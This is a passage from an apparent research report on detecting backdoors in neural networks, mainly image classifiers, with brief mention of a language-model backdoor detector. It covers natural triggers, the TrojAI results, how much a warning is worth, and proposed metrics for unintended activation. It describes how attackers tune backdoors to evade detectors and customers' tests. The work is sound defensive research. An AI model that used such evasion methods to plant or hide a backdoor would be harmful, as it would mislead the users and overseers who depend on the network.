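Tao and colleagues call these inherent backdoors. Nobody planted them, so they don't meet the first condition for unintended activation, but a defender who sees only the outputs can't tell the difference. Success rates varied a great deal with the type of change. These are averages over 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, using the most successful target label in each:

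| Type of change | Pictures sent to one class |
| --- | --- |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Faint overlay | 86.4% |
| Photo filter | 68.0% |
| Warping | 31.5% |

A patch that sends 90% of pictures to one class is weak evidence of tampering. A slight warp that did the same would be much stronger evidence, because a deliberate search across 20 clean networks found no warp that sent more than 46.4% of pictures to one class.

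A search among changes to spatial frequencies also found some that sent an average of 89.4% of pictures to one class. These changes affected mainly high frequencies and looked like raindrops or ripples on water. This suggests that sensitivity to high frequencies is not proof of a low-pass backdoor.

However, an optimisation program produced all of these changes, and they don't show that saving pictures as JPEGs or blurring them would make a clean network assign most of them to one class. They are a strong reason to doubt evidence from trigger reconstruction, which uses the same kind of search, but a much weaker reason to doubt evidence from a shift that appears under ordinary processing. Inherent weaknesses of this kind would be a poor explanation for a network that gave 99% of JPEG files one label, as happened with the backdoor of Duan and colleagues.

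The search method also matters. Tao and colleagues tried an older reconstruction method, which smooths the network's responses before searching, on a clean ImageNet classifier. The patterns it found worked on only about 2% of pictures. Tao and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted to find inherent weaknesses. For someone looking only for tampering, finding no effective pattern in a clean network is the correct result, although one clean network is too few to establish a false alarm rate.

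### Separating planted triggers from natural ones

Inherent weaknesses partly reflect what the classes look like. Liu and colleagues describe a clean network that distinguishes hummingbirds from juncos. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels resembling a junco's eye and beak made it label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. Such a patch is a natural trigger, made of real features of the target class.

EX-RAY filters the results of trigger reconstruction by comparing two sets of internal features. It first finds the smallest set that separates the original class from the target class. Swapping the values of these features between a picture from each class must swap both labels. It then finds the set that separates ordinary pictures from the same pictures with the reconstructed trigger. If the two sets mostly overlap, the trigger is probably natural.

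Each set is a list M of numbers from 0 to 1, with one number per feature. EX-RAY treats a trigger as natural when

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

Suppose the classes differ in M₁ = (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). A trigger with M₂ = (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) overlaps by 1.8. The smaller of the two totals is also 1.8, so the trigger passes as natural. A trigger with M₂ = (0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1) overlaps by only 0.5 out of 2.5, and EX-RAY reports it as planted. (The full version also checks whether each set can do the other's job.)

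The TrojAI networks classify artificial traffic signs. The trigger in the backdoored ones is either a coloured polygon on the sign or an Instagram filter applied to the picture. The table shows how many networks ABS flagged by itself and how many remained after EX-RAY removed those with only natural triggers.

| Competition round and trigger | Backdoored, ABS | Clean, ABS | Backdoored, with EX-RAY | Clean, with EX-RAY |
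| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 198 | 19 |
| Round 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 204 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 200 | 46 |
| Round 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 105 | 53 |

In the second row, ABS searched for a transformation of the whole picture instead of a patch. It found one in more than half of the clean networks, so this kind of false alarm isn't limited to patches. The researchers had set ABS to accept large triggers so that it would miss few real ones, but this also raised the number of false alarms.

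EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms but also discarded some real backdoors, 56 of them in the first row. One of the discarded backdoors had a red polygon as its trigger, and the two signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, so the planted trigger looked like a natural difference between the classes.

An attacker can deliberately make a backdoor harder to detect. Liu and colleagues trained a network so that triggered pictures produced nearly the same internal values as real pictures of the target class. At the strongest setting that still gave a usable network, they could detect the backdoored network only by also flagging 65% of clean networks. The backdoored network's accuracy fell from 89% to 82%, a loss that a careful customer might notice.

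### What a warning is worth

The value of a warning also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1% of the networks on offer have a backdoor, and that some sign, such as a drift towards one class, appears in 60% of backdoored networks and 5% of clean ones. (All three numbers are invented.) Among 10,000 networks, 100 have a backdoor and 60 of those show the sign. Of the 9,900 clean ones, 495 show it. The probability that a network with the sign has a backdoor is

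60 / (60 + 495) ≈ 10.8%

or about 11%. The sign is twelve times as common in backdoored networks, yet eight out of nine warnings are false, because there are so many more clean networks to raise them.

The TrojAI results allow the same calculation with measured rates. In the first row of the table, ABS flagged 92.0% of backdoored networks and 39.5% of clean ones. If only 1% of networks had a backdoor, a warning would be right 2.3% of the time. EX-RAY flagged 71.7% and 3.4%, so its warnings would be right about 17% of the time. Half of the networks in the competition had backdoors, so its accuracy figures look much better than what a customer would experience.

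Other grounds for suspicion change the result considerably. If the network comes from a supplier whose networks are backdoored one time in five, the invented sign gives

(0.20 · 0.60) / (0.20 · 0.60 + 0.80 · 0.05) = 75%

That could justify rejecting the network, while 11% is better treated as a reason for closer inspection.

### What silence is worth

A customer learns little when the sign doesn't appear. In the same example, 40 of the 100 backdoored networks and 9,405 of the clean ones don't show it, so its absence lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.42%.

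Even that assumes that 60% of backdoored networks show the sign. Ordinary input changes would probably reveal fewer backdoored networks, because they seldom resemble a patch or any other added pattern.

Small changes designed to cause errors can also fail to reveal a backdoor. Abad and colleagues altered pictures just enough to make backdoored networks give any wrong label, and the attacker's target class was among the least common results. With the warping backdoor on CIFAR-10, it made up only about 1% of the wrong labels. The changes pushed each picture into the nearest wrong class, which for most pictures wasn't the target. They conclude that a lack of errors toward the target class is not evidence that a network has no backdoor.

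Attackers can make a backdoored network less likely to show the sign by adding correctly labelled near-matches to the training data, as with the low-pass filters and the bandanas, or by requiring a second, secret trigger. Suppose these methods reduce the share of backdoored networks that show the sign from 60% to 10%. Then 90 of the 100 backdoored networks pass the test, and a network that passes still has a 0.95% chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1% before the test. If the share fell to 5%, the rate for clean networks, passing would not change the probability of a backdoor. An attacker who trains the network can also run the customer's likely tests before delivery and adjust the backdoor until the network passes.

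## How tests of defences should count unintended activation

Tests of backdoor defences usually report the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, but neither measures how often the network gives the attacker's answer to a clean picture that has been compressed, blurred or resized.

### What benchmarks report

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, built a platform with 8 attacks and 14 defences, and with 6 measures for scoring attacks and 10 for scoring defences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, went further and evaluated 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. Besides ASR and clean accuracy, they report the share of triggered pictures that get their correct label back. They also combine the two usual numbers into a defence effectiveness rate:

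DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔC) + 1) / 2

Here ΔASR is the fall in the ASR, ΔC is the fall in clean accuracy, and a perfect defence scores 1. If blurring every input lowers the ASR from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 88%, the score is (0.95 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.95. The score is the same whether the new errors are spread over all the wrong labels or are all predictions of the target class.

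A test in *TrojanZoo* nearly separates these two cases. Pang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 pictures, enlarged them again, and measured the accuracy of a clean network and several backdoored ones. The clean network lost 4.0 percentage points, and networks with eight different backdoors lost between 4.0 and 4.9. The small gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that resizing activated few of these backdoors, because accuracy doesn't show which wrong labels the networks assigned.

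A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network predicts each label for each true class, would show unintended activations. Wu and colleagues include one among their 18 analysis tools, but not among their five standard measures.

Abbasi and colleagues recommend that tests of defences report the delay a defence causes, a detector's rates of correct and false alarms, and any harm a cleaning step does to clean inputs. They don't say to count target-class predictions, though these are surely one such harm.

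Most existing counts of unintended activation appear in papers about attacks. Existing counts include false positive rates for hats and scarves, for everyday chatbot queries and, more recently, for video. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a particular spatial relation between two objects. The backdoor still activated on 0.47% to 3.92% of frames where the relation fell outside the attacker's chosen range. In the video with the most unusual results, the false activations came from frames just outside the range, so the rate depends heavily on how many borderline frames a test includes.

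Wenger and colleagues note that false positives risk exposing an attacker's backdoor. Defenders have at least as good a reason as attackers to count false positives, because the defenders' users get the wrong answers.

### Pictures that already belong to the target class

A count of target-class predictions can be very misleading if the test set includes pictures of the target class. Duan and colleagues report the share of pictures that their JPEG-conditioned network assigned to the target class after three other operations.

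| Operation | MNIST | German traffic signs | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG2000 | 0.0984 | 0.0055 | 0.2808 |
| Fewer colours | 0.0984 | 0.0055 | 0.2808 |
| Random noise | 0.0984 | 0.0055 | 0.2808 |

The reported activation rates for noise, 28% on faces and about half a per cent on traffic signs, are probably roughly the target class's share of each test set. On each dataset, three unrelated operations gave the same rate to four decimal places, so probably none of them activated the backdoor.

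The class sizes fit this fairly well. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so 0.0984 means 984 of them, and 980 of the test digits are zeros. The traffic-sign set has 12,630 test pictures, so 0.0055 means 69 or 70, and its smallest classes, including the first class, have 60 each. If the attacker chose the first class as the target both times, as is common, the network gave the target label to the pictures that belonged to that class and to a few others. For CelebA, 0.2808 agrees with the compression tests of Li and colleagues, which suggest a share of a little over a quarter.

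This explanation is an inference, because the main text of the paper gives neither the target class nor its share of each test set. It is also odd that no predictions seem to have changed, since noise would normally change at least a few, especially on CelebA, where the network gets a fifth of clean pictures wrong. Perhaps all three operations were too mild to change any.

The remedy is to leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, as *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) does for triggered inputs. It calculates the attack success rate for a class by dividing the number of inputs that the network wrongly assigns to that class by the number that don't belong to it. Counted this way, the MNIST rate falls from 9.84% to 4 out of 9,020, or 0.04%, if the target was zero and the network recognised every zero.

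### The excess activation rate

Leaving out the target class removes one source of error, but two others remain. A network may assign some unprocessed pictures to the target class, and processing causes mistakes even in a clean network. The excess activation rate subtracts both. It isn't an established measure, and neither of the two benchmarks uses it.

Take only pictures from outside the target class. Let b₀ be the share that the backdoored network assigns to the target class before an operation and b₁ the share afterwards. Let c₀ and c₁ be the same shares for a clean network trained in the same way. Then

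excess activation rate = (b₁ − b₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

With invented numbers for 9,000 pictures:

| Network | Sent to target before | Sent to target after | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | 45 | 480 | 435 |
| Clean | 45 | 90 | 45 |

The excess is (435 − 45) / 9,000, or 4.33%. Looking only at the backdoored network after the operation would have given 5.33%.

The random choice of pictures makes the measured rate uncertain by roughly half a percentage point either way. Differences between networks may matter more. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values make different mistakes, and in the resizing test of Pang and colleagues, the accuracy loss for a single type of backdoor had a standard deviation of up to 0.6 points. An excess of half a point from one pair of networks therefore means little. Measuring how much the rate varies requires several networks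 of each kind.

If the attacker added correctly labelled blurry pictures to narrow the backdoor, the clean network should be trained on them too. Otherwise it will make more mistakes on blurry pictures than the backdoored network would have made without its backdoor, and the subtraction will hide real activations.

The rate is also a net figure, so pictures that an operation moves into the target class can be cancelled out by others that it moves out. If the clean network already sends 60% of processed pictures to the target class, a backdoor can add at most 40 percentage points, so a small excess doesn't show that the backdoor rarely activates. Publishing all four shares, and the result for each picture, would avoid both problems.

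The excess also does not show why a backdoor activated. The operation may have produced something like the trigger, or it may only have made pictures harder to recognise, like the small faces that Pasquini and Böhme's network assigned to the target class. The excess rightly includes both cases, because the poisoning caused both. Testing a second operation that lowers the clean network's accuracy by the same amount could help to tell them apart. If blur and noise each lower it by three points and only blur produces an excess, blur probably resembles the trigger. If both produce an excess, the network may default to the target class when pictures are hard to recognise.

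### A test plan

The plan below is a proposal. Its requirement to report on clean inputs follows Abbasi and colleagues, but its method for counting activations and most of its comparisons have no such source.

| What to vary | Settings | What the comparison measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Clean and backdoored, several of each | Errors unrelated to the backdoor |
| Input | Clean and triggered | Whether the operation supplies the trigger, destroys it or leaves it working |
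| Operation | None, then several strengths | Which settings activate the backdoor |
| Defence | Absent, then present | Whether the defence raises or lowers the excess |

For each operation at each strength, that makes 16 combinations, half of which (those without the operation) the tester has to run only once.

Tests should cover a range of settings for each operation, because one mild and one harsh setting can miss a backdoor that responds to values in between. The rotation backdoors responded to a middle range of angles, and the low-pass filter backdoors may respond to a middle range of radii. Tests should also combine operations in both orders, since compressing a picture before shrinking it leaves different traces from compressing it afterwards.

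The tester should make the files with the software, formats and settings that the deployed system will use. For JPEG, the tester should record the quantisation tables, because programs define quality numbers differently.

The choice of test images matters as much as the format. Duan and colleagues found that JPEG compression hardly changed the ASR of any attack on MNIST, which they attribute to the lack of fine detail in the digits' plain backgrounds. A test on digits could therefore make an operation look harmless when it causes problems in photographs. Most defences in *BackdoorBench* also scored much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three simpler datasets, and Wu and colleagues recommend larger datasets for future tests.

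If the defence cleans the input, the tester should apply the user's operation first, as when a phone compresses a picture before the defender blurs it. If the defence repairs the network, the tester should rerun every operation on the repaired network as well as check that the original trigger has stopped working. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) reports that repaired networks with an attack success rate near zero still reacted internally to triggered pictures much as they had before the repair.

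### When the target class is unknown

A researcher who planted the backdoor knows the target class, but a customer has to calculate the rise for every class and look for one that stands out.

With many classes, one will often stand out by chance. Suppose the customer uses a threshold that a harmless class crosses one time in twenty. With the 43 classes of German traffic signs, and treating them as independent, the probability that at least one crosses it is

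1 − 0.95⁴³ ≈ 89%

A threshold that a harmless class crosses about one time in 860 brings this back to roughly 5%. Another way is to pick the suspicious class with half of the pictures and measure its rise with the other half.

Some backdoors have no single target class. If a trigger moves every label to the next one on the list, each class loses about as many pictures as it gains, so the class totals change little. The customer then needs the confusion matrix, which would show speed limit signs being classified as the next sign on the list.

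The customer also lacks a clean network trained in the same way, so if a network keeps misclassifying one category, the customer can't easily tell whether it has a backdoor or is just badly trained. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that false alarms of this sort were a major problem throughout TrojAI, even though the programme was well funded. The organisers tried to make their test networks as accurate as possible, partly to reduce these false alarms.

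A customer who has no clean version of the network they received could train another of the same design on other data and compare the two networks' errors. The new network's errors would only approximate those of a clean version, so a difference is only a reason to investigate further.

### When no picture activates the backdoor

A test may find no activations at all. That doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that none of n independent pictures activates the backdoor is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, for small p,

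p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one activation in more than 95% of such tests.

| Pictures tested, none activated | Upper limit on the rate | Activations a day among 200,000 pictures, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 9,000 | 0.033% | 67 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

Pang and colleagues used 100 pairs of clean and triggered inputs for each backdoored network. That sample is large enough to measure an ASR near 100%, but too small to rule out an unintended activation rate of 2%.

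The limit holds only for pictures like those in the test, and it assumes that the test pictures are independent. Frames of a video are not independent, so a thousand frames of one parked car may contain little more information than a few photographs.

Small counts above zero are nearly as uncertain. Zhang and Pei found about five false activations with five-word triggers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 0.23%. Four-word triggers had the same rounded rate, so the fifth word might have halved the true rate or had no effect.

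### Scoring a detector

Some defences try to detect triggers in the input without changing it. Pang and colleagues score these by the share of triggered inputs they catch and the share of clean inputs they wrongly flag. If a user compresses a photograph and the compression sets off the backdoor, a detector that flags the photograph is scored as raising a false alarm because nobody applied the trigger, even though the flag kept the user from receiving the attacker's answer.

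*SpecGuard* (2026), which describes a detector for language models, includes the opposite case, where a query contains the trigger but the backdoor fails to activate. The detector has a small model draft the answer and measures how much of the draft the large model accepts. An activated backdoor usually makes the two models disagree. If the backdoor doesn't activate, the large model answers normally and the detector misses the trigger. This counts as an error, although no harm follows. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked like clean ones because the attacks hardly ever failed, but a less reliable backdoor would produce many more such misses.

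Testers can avoid both problems by recording, for each input, whether someone applied the trigger in order to attack and whether the backdoor activated.

| | Backdoor activated | Backdoor did not activate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger applied in order to attack | Successful attack | Failed attack |
| Trigger not applied | Unintended activation | Ordinary input |

A detector meant to protect users should catch everything in the left column, while one meant to identify attackers should catch everything in the top row. Publishing a separate score for each of the four cells would let readers judge a detector for either purpose.

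Two hypothetical detectors each examine the 9,000 compressed clean pictures from the example above, 480 of which the backdoored network assigned to the target class.

| | Flagged among the 480 | Flagged among the other 8,520 | False alarm rate, usual scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A | 360 | 90 | 5% |
| Detector B | 24 | 426 | 5% |

Detector A prevents 360 target-class answers. Detector B flags pictures at random and prevents 24. The usual score is the same for both.

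Counting these detections as false alarms can even favour the worse detector. Pang and colleagues fix the false alarm rate at 5% and then compare how many triggered inputs each detector finds. If their clean pictures included these compressed ones, a detector that flagged all 480 would exceed the 5% limit even if it flagged no ordinary pictures. The tester would have to make it less sensitive, and it would then find fewer real triggers.

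It is harder to tell whether the backdoor activated in a particular picture than to estimate how often it activates. In the example, about 390 of the 480 pictures are activations and about 90 are ordinary errors, but nothing shows which are which. A reasonable rule is to count a picture as a probable activation if the backdoored network labelled it correctly before the operation and assigned it to the target class afterwards, and most of the clean networks did not assign it to that class. Pictures that fail this rule belong in a separate group, because counting them as either activations or ordinary errors would distort the score.

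Even a correct flag does not identify who is responsible. An operator who treats every flag as an attempted attack will end up accusing people who only saved a photograph.

### What the plan costs

Running small pictures through a classifier is cheap. Four operations at five strengths make 20 settings, and the 12 ordered pairs of different operations, at one strength each, bring the total to 32, or 33 with unprocessed pictures. With ten clean and ten backdoored networks and 20,000 inputs (10,000 pictures, each with and without the trigger), that is

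20 × 33 × 20,000 = 13.2 million

classifications. At an assumed speed of 5,000 pictures a second, they take about 44 minutes.

The defences can take far longer. Pang and colleagues timed several on one graphics card:

| Defence | Time | 10,000 pictures at all 33 settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP, which blends each input with other pictures | 0.18 s per picture | 17 hours |
| NEO, which covers parts of each input | 7.7 s per picture | 29 days |
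| Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers | 30 minutes per network | – |

The last column is for a single network. Neural Cleanse examines the network, not its inputs, so extra operations don't add to its running time. For a slow defence like NEO, the tester can use a sample of the pictures. With 300 pictures per setting, the 33 settings take about 21 hours. If none of the 300 activates the backdoor, the activation rate at that setting is probably below 1%.

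Large benchmarks already include some of the clean networks these tests need. Wu and colleagues trained one for each of their 16 combinations of dataset and network design. Applying the 16 defences in their comparison to these networks would add 256 runs, about 2% of the 11,492 they have already done. Networks vary enough that one per combination is a small sample, but it is much better than having none.

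TrojAI is another source of backdoored networks. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 networks made for the programme, about half of them with backdoors and roughly 6,800 of them image classifiers, and the organisers released benchmark sets to the public. A researcher could match backdoored networks with clean ones of the same design, run compressed and resized pictures through both, and count unintended activations. This would take little effort and would cover triggers that weren't designed with compression in mind, for which there is the least evidence.

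A full grid of operations and strengths isn't worthwhile for every paper. Tests of a defence that repairs the network could start with the two or three operations its users perform most, at one mild and one moderate strength, and move on to the rest if any of these produces an excess. There is less reason to skip the test when the defence itself blurs or compresses every input, because the test needs only the pictures the defence has already processed and a count of their labels.

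### Cases outside the laboratory

Whether the effort is worthwhile also depends on how often backdoors occur in practice, and almost no cases have been recorded. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers had run TrojAI's detection methods on networks from public model repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

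None of the real incidents they describe involves a backdoor that an ordinary operation could set off. Models that someone had uploaded to a repository ran malicious code on the user's computer, without any hidden trigger. Spammers gradually taught Gmail's filter to accept unwanted mail. An intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model.

No one has confirmed a backdoor in a deployed network, so no one can have confirmed an unintended activation in one. Every measured case so far, from the compressed traffic signs to the volunteers in hats, comes from a network that researchers poisoned themselves.

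The empty record is weaker evidence than it may seem, because detectors can miss backdoors. If a detector never missed one, finding none in 1,000 networks would put the share with backdoors below 0.3%. If it catches only 70%, the limit rises to about 0.43%, and for types of backdoor it can't detect, the search sets no limit. Reese and colleagues report that methods that worked on one kind of network often failed on another, and that large language models were especially difficult.

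An unintended activation would also be easy to overlook. The person affected would see only a photo app mislabel a picture or a gate fail to recognise a face, and nobody would suspect a backdoor from one such error. To find the cause, operators would need at least the original picture, the processed version and the network's answer, and few keep all three together.
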